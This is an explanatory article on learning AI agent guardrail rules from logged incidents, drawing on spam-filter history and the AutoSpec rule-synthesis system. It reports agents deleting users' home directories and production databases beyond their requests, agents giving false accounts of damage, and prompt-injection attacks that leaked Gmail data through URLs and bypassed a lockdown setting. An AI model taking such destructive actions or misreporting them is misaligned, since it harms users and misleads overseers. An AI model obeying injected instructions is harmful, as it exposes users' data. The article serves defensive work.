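# Building AI agent guardrails from logged incidents when attackers adapt

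## How a guardrail rule grows out of an incident

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. A guardrail is a check outside the model that can allow one of the agent's actions, block it, or escalate it to a person. Developers base some guardrails on what they expect to go wrong and others on what agents have already done wrong, much as mail providers built spam filters from the spam they received. But rules built from past incidents can go out of date, because attackers study them and because agents and their users change.

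In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware found that a single crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from a user's Gmail inbox. The email contained a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in content an agent reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes. The agent leaked the data by including it in web addresses it opened. OpenAI responded with a rule that ChatGPT could open an address only exactly as it had received it. Zvika Babo of Radware then found a way to leak data without breaking that rule and reported it in September 2025. OpenAI fixed the problem in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026).

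The next rule was broader. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if that exact address already appears in an index of the public web, which a crawler compiles without access to anyone's conversations. Otherwise the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI had considered a list of trusted sites but found it too weak, because a trusted site can redirect a visitor elsewhere. The company also worried that frequent false alarms would train people to click through warnings.

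In June 2026 OpenAI added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing requests. Researchers at the security firm Check Point got around it through a different feature of the application, and OpenAI closed that gap on September 18, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). In both bypasses the researchers told OpenAI before they published, which a criminal would not have done.

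### What the terms mean

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model, a set of tools and a loop that connects them. On each pass, the model receives the current state, which includes the conversation so far and the output of earlier tools. It then issues a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as "shell" and the command to run. The result goes back to the model and the loop repeats. A trace is the recorded sequence of observations, tool calls and results in one session.

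A guardrail is made up of rules. In Ma and colleagues' scheme, a rule "fires" when a single event in a trace meets its condition, and one firing is enough to classify the whole trace as unsafe. But the labels used to learn the rules apply to whole sessions. A person often knows that a session ended badly without knowing which action caused it.

By definition, a guardrail operates outside the model. This matters because an agent can disregard a rule that is only an instruction. In a forum post titled *Agent ignores YOLO mode setting being off*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complained that the agent kept deleting files through the shell. The user added a rule against it, but the agent sometimes ran the deletion anyway. A guardrail between the agent and the shell would block the command unless it passed a check.

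An incident is a logged action or session that someone judges harmful, or a harmless one that a rule wrongly blocked. Public records mostly cover the harmful ones. The incident monitor behind OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), for example, works from press reports, which are unlikely to cover an agent wrongly blocked from emptying a temporary folder. Anyone improving a rule needs those cases too, because they are evidence that the rule is too broad.

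### One rule in three forms

Deletion makes a good running example. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from December 2025, when a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tidy an old repository. The agent ran a deletion command that included the user's home directory along with three project folders, and the developer permanently lost documents, photos and saved passwords. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has a product to promote, but the events were public. Two earlier cases had different mechanisms. In October a deletion started from the root of the file system. In November the agent tried to remove a folder it had misnamed, and the shell interpreted the folder's name as the home directory.

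Suppose a developer wants one rule against all of this. It could be a code condition, like this one from Ma and colleagues:

*r(e) = destructive_os_inst(e) ∧ ¬is_temp_file(e)*

Here *e* is an event, and each named part is a small function that returns true or false. The rule fires if the action is destructive and its target is not a temporary file. Anyone can read the rule and see why it fired, but it is only as good as its two functions, and somebody has to write one that recognizes every destructive action.

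A text pattern is simpler still. It compares a command's wording with a template, such as "anything that begins with `rm`", the Unix command for removing files. Claude Code lets users allow or deny commands this way, and its release notes show how such patterns grow. Anthropic widened its deny rules to catch commands that run inside a wrapper program, stopped automatically approving a search tool's built-in delete option, and added more macOS folders to its list of dangerous targets. By June 2026 Claude Code also blocked deletion of the home directory, but the block had failed when the stored path to that directory ended in a slash. *Compare Versions*, a page that reproduces the release notes, lists a fix for this bug.

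Each of these fixes covers one more way to write the same action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies the underlying weakness as filtering command strings without checking which files the commands touch. An agent can delete the same files from a Python script without using the forbidden word.

The third form is a written policy that a second model applies, such as "Deny permanent deletion of user data unless the user asked for it." *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network. Before Codex acts outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the action, weighing the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000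 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

A written policy can cover the wrapper program, the stray slash and the Python script in one sentence, but the results are less predictable. Testers at OpenAI misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped, and the company does not expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees. Some products mix the forms. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026), since August 2026 Claude Code users have been able to view and edit the rules its action classifier applies.

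### From log to retirement

Whatever its form, a rule built from incidents goes through six steps.

1. Log. The software that runs the agent records each tool call and its result.
2. Label. Someone marks actions or sessions as harmful or harmless. Ma and colleagues propose to use decisions that people make anyway, when they approve or reject an action the agent has put to them.
3. Learn. A person or a program collects counterexamples, the logged cases that the current rules classify wrongly, and edits the rules to get them right. AutoSpec, the system of Ma and colleagues, automates this step.
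4. Test. Developers run the edited rule over old traces, harmless ones included, to see what else it would have blocked.
5. Enforce. The rule goes live. It need not block outright: Claude Code asks the user before a catastrophic deletion, even when that user has switched off permission prompts, according to Anthropic.
6. Retire. Developers narrow or drop a rule that interrupts more than it protects. For users who skip permissions, Anthropic dropped the prompts before changes to several previously protected folders and settings files, and kept the one for deletions.

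The loop then starts again with new logs, but the rule now affects what they contain. A blocked action never finishes, so no one can tell from the log whether it would have done harm.

### How to score a rule

Testing a rule means counting its false positives, which are harmless actions it blocks, and its false negatives, which are harmful actions it lets through. The table compares two versions of the deletion rule on the same 1,000 logged actions, of which 20 are harmful. The counts are invented.

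| | Block every deletion | Block deletions, except of temporary files |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 18 | 16 |
| Harmful, let through (false negatives) | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless, blocked (false positives) | 72 | 4 |
| Harmless, let through | 908 | 976 |
| Precision | 18/90 = 20% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Recall | 18/20 = 90% | 16/20 = 80% |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of blocked actions that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful actions that the rule blocks. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are. Accuracy would be misleading here because a guardrail that never blocked anything would be right about 980 of the 1,000 actions.

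The version with the exception has a much higher F1 score, and its users would prefer it too, since it interrupts them needlessly four times instead of 72. But it also lets through four harmful deletions instead of two. F1 doesn't measure how much harm each error does, so if one of the two extra deletions is somebody's home directory, the version with the higher score is the wrong choice.

Attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, has a different denominator from recall. If an attacker tries 50 times to make the agent delete something and succeeds ten times, the rate is 20%. Recall is measured on a fixed log, while attack success rate depends on who is attacking and how much they know. An attacker who learns that temporary files are exempt can use that exemption in every attempt. The success rate may then approach 100% while recall on the old log stays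 at 80%.

Trębacz and colleagues had to measure recall on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer caught 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent did damage nobody had asked for, and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run an attacker's code or steal data. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the team considers most of the extra misses too minor to block.

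The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% are false positives only if the users were right to approve them, and the team says it built the reviewer partly because people approve commands they do not understand.

### Three sources of change

A rule that scores well today can score badly in six months without anyone editing it. The obvious cause is outsiders, who attack through content, as in the Gmail leak, or through requests, when an agent accepts instructions from strangers. OpenAI tries to get ahead of them by attacking its own browser agent with an automated system trained by reinforcement learning and patching the weaknesses it finds, as *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes.

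Legitimate users also change their behavior. A team that starts rebuilding its test database every night will set off a deletion rule every night, though nothing harmful has happened. If the interruptions continue, people loosen the guardrail themselves. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which permits nearly anything a program can do.

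The agent also changes with each new model. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 began to report missing files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), traced a handful of cases to the same pattern. The model, running with full access and no sandbox, tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, then deleted the home directory by mistake. A rule that exempts temporary files could easily allow such a deletion.

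Another user lost the contents of a live database when the model ran what it called "destructive integration tests", according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. A pattern that looks for `rm` would not match a test run. No attacker was involved in either case. OpenAI responded to the new model's mistakes by adding safeguards and changing its documentation, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports. Machine learning researchers call the general problem concept drift, in which old rules become less accurate because the traffic or the line between harmful and harmless has changed.

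### Why compare agents with email

Spam filtering has one of the longest records of this cycle. In *Email Spam Filtering*, Cormack (2008) traces it from administrators intervening case by case, to hand-written rules like those in the open-source filter SpamAssassin, to filters that learn from examples. Users supply many of those examples by reporting spam in the inbox or good mail in the quarantine folder.

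Sending mail costs so little that a spam campaign can make money if one recipient in ten thousand responds, and by 2008 organized crime had crowded out the small-time sellers of the 1990s. Spammers disguised their messages to get past filters, and some sent mail designed to corrupt what a filter learned. Cormack still judged the filters of his day remarkably effective, despite what he reports as a common belief that filters become obsolete as fast as people invent them. This history gives some reason to think that learned rules can keep working against professional attackers.

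Mistakes in email filtering usually do less harm, however. A missed spam message is usually a nuisance (fraud and malware are the exceptions), and a good message in quarantine can still be retrieved. One missed agent action can be irreversible, as the developer with the emptied Mac found. Whether the damage can be undone is sometimes a matter of luck. In April 2026, a Cursor agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds. The hosting company's interface allowed a single call to erase the data and its backups without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026). PocketOS eventually got the data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

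A mail filter also judges one message at a time, whereas an agent can do harm through a series of steps that are each harmless alone. Ma and colleagues give the example of reading a password file and then calling an outside service. The agent is trying to finish its task, not to defeat the guardrail as a spammer tries to defeat a filter. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this still puts it under pressure to treat an approval check as one more obstacle. Codex therefore halts a session after repeated denials.

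The largest practical difference may be the supply of examples. During the Sobig virus outbreak of 2003, Cormack's filter caught more than five gigabytes of infected mail a day. For agents, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which an agent caused damage with no attacker involved.

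## What the logs record and how incidents get their labels

Agent developers have few harmful examples to learn from, so each one needs to be usable. The log has to show what the agent did, and someone has to decide whether it was harmful.

### What an agent log holds

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that the record of an agent's tool call should include the tool's name, but the call's arguments and result are optional. By default, the standard also leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs, because they are bulky and often contain personal data. With those settings, the log of the emptied Mac would show that the agent had used the shell but not which command it ran, so nobody could learn a rule about deletion from it.

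Logs record more when a developer opts in. The logging framework in *AgentTrace* (2026) sorts this material into the agent's reasoning, its operations and their context. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly contain inputs, outputs and timings, but less often reasoning or permissions. Missing permissions make labeling harder, because whether a deletion counts as an incident can depend on whether the user authorized it.

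A command also may not reveal its effects. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent builds a project containing a malicious component. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the build script reads the user's login key and changes the shell's settings. Tools that monitor the operating system can detect these actions, but they don't record what the agent was trying to do, so they cannot distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one, as *AgentSight* (2025) points out. The AgentSight tool monitors both the agent's exchanges with the model and their effects on the system.

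Even a detailed log may be poor evidence because, as *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes, agent records are seldom protected against undetected changes. The agent's own account is no substitute. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers public reports of file misuse. In the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologized in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%.

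### Approvals and rejections

Each time an agent asks for permission, the user's answer provides a label without extra labeling work, but nearly all of these labels are approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users rejected plans more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presented.

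Most of the approved commands were probably safe. To test how people respond to dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the classifier, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code. But even if real users rejected dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

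These figures give a rough idea of how informative one click is as a label. Suppose users approve 97% of safe actions and 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89, so it is very weak evidence that the action is safe. A rejection multiplies the odds by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a rejected action still has less than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous.

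People also reject actions for reasons unrelated to harm. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, who reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task or chose an unsuitable approach. A system that counts every rejection as an incident would learn to block harmless mistakes as well as harmful actions. Approvals may also be unreliable labels, even when they come from developers who review code carefully. Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

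Many agent actions run without a person approving or rejecting them. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely.

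### Reports from users

A user's report of harm is more reliable than a click on a prompt because the user has usually seen the result. The typical error is that harm goes unreported. Where *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* could establish when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% never noticed. The unnoticed cases typically involved stolen credentials and are on record only because security researchers described them. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since most of it would never be reported.

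*On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* (Cormack and Lynam, 2006) provides a measured error rate for email. It covers 49,086 messages that one person, "X", received from August 2003 to March 2004. X used the filter SpamAssassin, regularly checked both the inbox and the spam folder, and reported its mistakes. To find mistakes X had missed, Cormack and Lynam ran other filters over the same mail. X then rechecked every message where a filter disagreed with the existing label, and they all repeated the process until no labels changed.

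After X's original corrections, 1.06% of the spam and 0.09% of the good mail still had the wrong label. About three-fifths of these mislabeled messages were delivery failure notices for spam that someone had sent in X's name. They had arrived in a burst, and X skipped over many of them. Errors were rare overall but clustered around an unusual wave of spam, when a filter most needs new labels.

### A model as judge

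A model can label every action without the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but its mistakes are more systematic. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls and missed 17% of the overeager actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

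In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier normally sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tools' output, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's explanations influenced the verdict.

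This kind of error does more damage when a model's verdicts are also used to judge a guardrail. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. If the grader infers consent as readily as the classifier did, it will miss some of the harm that the classifier let through, and the comparison will make the classifier look better than it is. Rules learned from such grades would miss the same kinds of harm, and an attacker who can cause a wrong verdict may be able to introduce a bad rule.

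### Human reviewers

People with time to read a whole trace can catch mistakes by users and models, but this takes so long that their labels are scarce. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterward. The company says the set is small because each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. The set also omits actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

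Reviewers' standards can slip too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared early and late decisions by people who review agent-written code for open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers put less effort into their comments. The typical size of a change stayed flat, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Growing trust in better agents could explain some of this, but the team thinks habituation under a rising workload fits the evidence better. Labeling incidents is a different job from reviewing code, but anyone who reads agent traces all day works under similar pressure.

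People can save effort by reviewing only disagreements, as Cormack and Lynam did, but this method would miss any message that X and every filter had misjudged in the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* was more thorough. It analyzed 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's output. That is practical for 290 reports but not for millions of tool calls.

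### Blocked actions have no outcome

When a rule blocks a deletion, the log looks the same whether the folder held temporary build files or the only copy of someone's thesis. Statisticians call this problem censoring. Harmful actions that get through may eventually cause visible damage, but wrongful blocks tend to leave no sign that they were wrong. A developer who treats every blocked action as a confirmed incident will therefore count the rule's mistakes as evidence that it works.

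Cormack and Lynam measured something similar. With accurate corrections after each message, SpamAssassin missed 1.51% of spam. When they fed the filter's own verdicts back to it as if they were correct, it missed 8.11%, only slightly better than the 9.49% it missed using its fixed rules alone.

For the same reason, a count of blocked actions is weak evidence of how well a guardrail works. About 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial by Claude Code's classifier, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks. But that figure would be the same if most denials were mistakes. After a denial, the agent usually finds another way to do the job, so a wrongful block causes little disruption but is easy to overlook.

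One remedy is shadow mode, in which the rule runs and records what it would have blocked but lets the action go ahead, so developers can see the outcome. Harmful actions go ahead too, so shadow mode best suits actions that people can undo. Better tools can make more actions reversible. YoloFS, the file system presented in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents detected and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. However, staging cannot undo the leak of a password.

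Developers can also have people review a sample of the blocked and allowed actions, chosen either at random or for being close to the system's decision threshold. *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (Martins da Cruz and Cormack, 2009) describes both options. Borderline cases often improve a filter more per label, but a random sample makes it simpler to estimate the filter's overall error rate. Reviewers cost money, and they still have to guess what a blocked action would have done. They also need to see user data, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that storing it requires explicit policies on retention and access. Anthropic's graded sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to such use, and those users may not be typical.

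Decoys provide labels without a reviewer. Email filtering companies set up "spam traps", addresses that exist only to attract spam, so anything that arrives is almost certainly spam. *“In vivo” spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) describes them as easy to create. An equivalent for agents might be a fake password that no legitimate task requires. But decoys supply only harmful examples, and they mostly catch attackers, not agents that make honest mistakes. A filter trained with fresh examples of only one kind can also learn the wrong distinction. Martins da Cruz and Cormack found that when they combined recent spam with older good mail, the filter could use cues such as the date in a message's header to separate new messages from old ones instead of spam from good mail.

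### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of which are harmful. A rule with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches nine of the ten. It also blocks about 1,000 harmless actions, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 34 hours to find the nine incidents. Precision improves only if the false positive rate falls a long way:

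| False positive rate | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

With the same error rates, the original rule would have a precision above 99.9% on email like that in X's mailbox, where 81.6% of messages were spam. Out of a million such messages, it would catch about 734,000 spam messages and block 184 good ones. Because precision depends so heavily on the mix of spam and good mail, Cormack and Lynam recommend reporting the error rates for each separately and calculating precision afterward.

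The harmful action that the rule missed is harder to find. It is one of about 999,000 allowed actions, so a random sample of 1,000 would have roughly a 0.1% chance of including it. Finding no harmful actions in such a sample is therefore weak evidence that the rule missed nothing. If each action independently has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of finding no harm in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", under which the true rate after *n* trials without an incident could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than ten actions in a million are harmful, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 and find nothing. Cormack and Lynam's exact calculation gives nearly the same result as this approximation, with an upper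 limit of 0.07% for a filter that made no errors on 4,150 good messages.

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and trials with agents often aren't independent. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with the classifier on. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to 3/72, or 4%. Neither figure applies to an attacker who studies the classifier and writes a new scenario.

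### Lessons from live email

The share of harmful cases also changes over time. Fawcett, then at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, complained in 2003 that researchers were treating spam filtering as a matter of sorting a fixed pile of text. He listed what makes filtering live mail harder:

- **Shifting proportions.** In one user's mail, spam ranged from 32% to 90% of each day's messages within a single month. A filter that is best at one proportion may not be best at another.
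- **Unequal error costs.** Losing a good message is usually far worse than seeing a piece of spam, but how much worse varies from user to user, and researchers rarely know.
- **Changing content.** Some topics are permanent, some return every Christmas, and some appear suddenly. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and the words specific to it soon lost most of their value as clues.
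- **Disguised text.** Spammers broke up telltale words with punctuation or invisible code, so filters had to interpret a message before they could classify it.
- **Adaptive opponents.** Spammers learned how filters worked and changed their messages in response.

All of this applies to agents, except that wrongly blocking an action is often the less serious error, since the agent typically has to retry only once, according to Anthropic.

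Cormack and Lynam built their test around these conditions. They gave each filter X's messages one at a time, in the order they arrived, and provided the correct label after the filter classified each one. Many earlier studies used cross-validation, which shuffles the messages, trains the filter on most of them and tests it on the rest. Suppose five nearly identical spam messages arrive in a burst. A filter in real use may miss the first and then learn to catch the others. After shuffling, the filter has almost certainly seen some of the five in training, so the test hardly measures how it handles unfamiliar messages.

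In this test SpamAssassin wrongly filtered out six of 9,038 good messages (0.07%) and missed 605 of 40,048 spam messages (1.51%). Its fixed rules alone did worse, and their estimated miss rate rose from 7.7% to 11.4% over the eight months. The filters that learned from corrections showed no such increase.

Agent developers could also replay their traces in order, but getting feedback as prompt and reliable would be harder. Each filter received a correct label immediately after every message, whereas the owner of a deleted folder may not notice for weeks.

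## How incidents are turned into rules

Once an incident has a label, someone has to work out how the guardrail should change. Anthropic's developers did this by hand when they widened Claude Code's deletion rules one command at a time. Several research systems now automate this work, some by editing rules in code and others by having a language model write policies in plain English.

AutoSpec, Ma and colleagues' system, edits code, normally starting from rules an expert has written in AgentSpec, a rule language for agents from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2026). A model can also write the starting rules, but they may have large gaps. In the AgentSpec team's test, the robot rules written by OpenAI's o1 model had a precision of about 96% but a recall of only 71%.

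### Editing a code rule

AutoSpec needs the current rules, a set of traces that people have labeled safe or unsafe, and a library of predicates, the true-or-false functions that make up a rule. Ma and colleagues used libraries of 16 to 24 predicates, which is already too many to try every combination. A condition can require, forbid or ignore each predicate, so 20 predicates allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible conditions.

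AutoSpec therefore replays every trace through the current rules and collects the counterexamples, which are the traces that the rules classified wrongly. It has to broaden the rules if they missed an unsafe trace and tighten them if they flagged a safe one. Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which one component proposes a program, another finds a case where the program fails, and the failure guides the next proposal.

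The next step is to find predicates that separate the missed unsafe traces from the wrongly flagged safe ones. AutoSpec does this with inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples. The solver receives a list of which predicates hold at which events, with the missed unsafe traces as positive examples and the wrongly flagged safe traces as negative examples. It looks for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of every positive example and no negative one. The combination can have several branches, such as "A and B, or C and D". Preferring small combinations keeps the rules readable and makes them less likely to overfit to a handful of cases.

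The solver only nominates predicates. AutoSpec then inserts them into the rules with four edit operators:

| Operator | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | Adds a condition that must also hold | The rule fires less often |
| AddException | Adds a condition that must not hold | The rule fires less often |
| Relax | Removes a condition | The rule fires more often |
| AddDisjunct | Adds an alternative branch | The rules fire more often |

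The deletion rule shows how these edits build up. It might begin as *destructive_os_inst(e)*, which blocks harmless deletions of temporary files. AddException produces the version with *¬is_temp_file(e)*. If that version misses deletions that a Python script carries out with a function called `shutil.rmtree`, AddDisjunct can add a branch for them:

*r(e) = (destructive_os_inst(e) ∧ ¬is_temp_file(e)) ∨ uses_shutil_rmtree(e)*

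The new branch doesn't inherit the exception, so the rule now blocks a Python script that clears a temporary folder. AutoSpec would need another counterexample to correct that.

AutoSpec scores each candidate on all the labeled traces and picks the one with the highest F1. Ties go to the candidate with higher precision, then to the one with fewer unresolved counterexamples, and then to the one with fewer rules. AutoSpec adopts the winner only if it beats the current rules, and otherwise stops. The score on these traces can never fall, but the search can get stuck on a rule that no single edit improves. An edit that catches a missed attack may also cause new false alarms, and so score worse than no edit. AutoSpec therefore also tries several edits at once. Without this feature, F1 on the coding traces reached 0.72 instead of 0.98.

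### A worked example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the process with ten unsafe scripts, 15 safe ones and a rule that flags every network call:

*r(e) = net_call(e)*

They give some of the counts, and the rest follow. The rule catches nine of the ten unsafe scripts but also flags 12 of the 15 safe ones, so its precision is 9/21, or 43%. Nine of the 12 false alarms are scripts that use a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. In the first iteration, the solver finds the predicate that sets these scripts apart, and AutoSpec adds it as an exception:

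*r(e) = net_call(e) ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr(e)*

Precision rises to 9/12, or 75%, while recall stays at 90%. F1 goes from 0.58 to 0.82.

The second iteration deals with the unsafe script that the rule missed. This script steals credentials, but it reaches the network by launching a separate program, so *net_call* is false. Further conditions on the existing rule can't help, because the rule never fires on this script in the first place. The solver finds that the script reads credentials and contacts an external host, and AutoSpec adds a branch:

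*r(e) = (net_call(e) ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr(e)) ∨ (rd_cred(e) ∧ ext_host(e))*

The rule now catches all ten unsafe scripts. If the new branch adds no false alarms, the rule still flags three safe scripts, so its precision is 77% and its F1 is 0.87 when AutoSpec stops.

The example doesn't explain how a rule that checks one event at a time, as Ma and colleagues define it, can detect a script that reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another. The new branch works only if one of its predicates covers earlier steps, so that *rd_cred* means "this session has read credentials" and not just "this action reads credentials". Ma and colleagues allow predicates to depend on history, but a person has to write them that way.

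### How well the edited rules did

The team tested AutoSpec on 291 traces, 191 from coding agents and 100 from simulated household robots, which had to avoid hazards such as carrying liquids near electronics. The table compares AutoSpec with the expert's original rules, a language model that judged each trace after seeing ten labeled examples, and a version of AutoSpec that ranked predicates by how many traces they covered instead of using a logic solver.

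| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding agents** | | | |
| Expert's rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 |
| Model as judge | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 |
| AutoSpec without the solver | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 |
| AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| **Household robots** | | | |
| Expert's rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Model as judge | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without the solver | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
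| AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

The expert's coding rules raised 31 false alarms, which AutoSpec cut to two. The expert's robot rules raised none but missed 35 unsafe traces, and AutoSpec reduced the misses to three. Most of the improvement came from the solver. Without it, AutoSpec's coding rules were worse than the ones it started with, because they fit the learning traces too closely and missed two-thirds of the unsafe test cases. Random edits were no better than leaving the rules alone. The full search took 20 seconds or less on a laptop.

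The headline scores are probably too high. Ma and colleagues present them as results on traces that AutoSpec had not learned from, but the robot counts add up to all 52 unsafe robot traces in the dataset, and both F1 scores are identical to those they report for the traces AutoSpec did learn from. In a separate test, which is a better guide, AutoSpec learned from a random 70% of the traces and classified the other 30%, with an F1 of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots.

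Even this test may have been easier than real use. The language model GPT-5.1-Codex wrote the tasks behind all 100 safe coding traces. The tasks were meant to involve harmless operations that resembled the dangerous ones but didn't trigger the security predicates. Ma and colleagues say this makes it a hard test for false alarms. But AutoSpec builds its rules from those same predicates, so the safe scripts may have been easier to recognize than real ones.

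The random split probably helped too. The unsafe coding traces cover 25 types of risk, with up to four traces of each type, so many test cases closely resembled traces AutoSpec had learned from. Cormack and Lynam avoided this problem with email by replaying messages in the order they arrived. AutoSpec also had careful labels rather than users' hurried approvals, and no attacker was adapting to its rules.

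AutoSpec has a more basic limit, which is that it can recombine the predicates in its library but can't invent new ones. If no predicate recognizes `shutil.rmtree`, no number of counterexamples will produce a rule about it. A developer can still use the counterexamples left over at the end to find gaps in the library. Wang et al. (2026) rely less on a person to supply the facts. Their system uses models to extract facts from written incident reports and visual recordings, then uses a logic solver to look for safety rules. The rules therefore depend on how accurately the models extract the facts.

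In return for these limits, developers get rules they can inspect and change. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to rate AutoSpec's rules and the model judge's explanations on a five-point scale. The practitioners rated how easy each system would be to modify, giving the rules an average of 4.83 and the model 2.73. One participant worried that a small change to a model's instructions might accidentally unblock something else.

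### Policies in plain English

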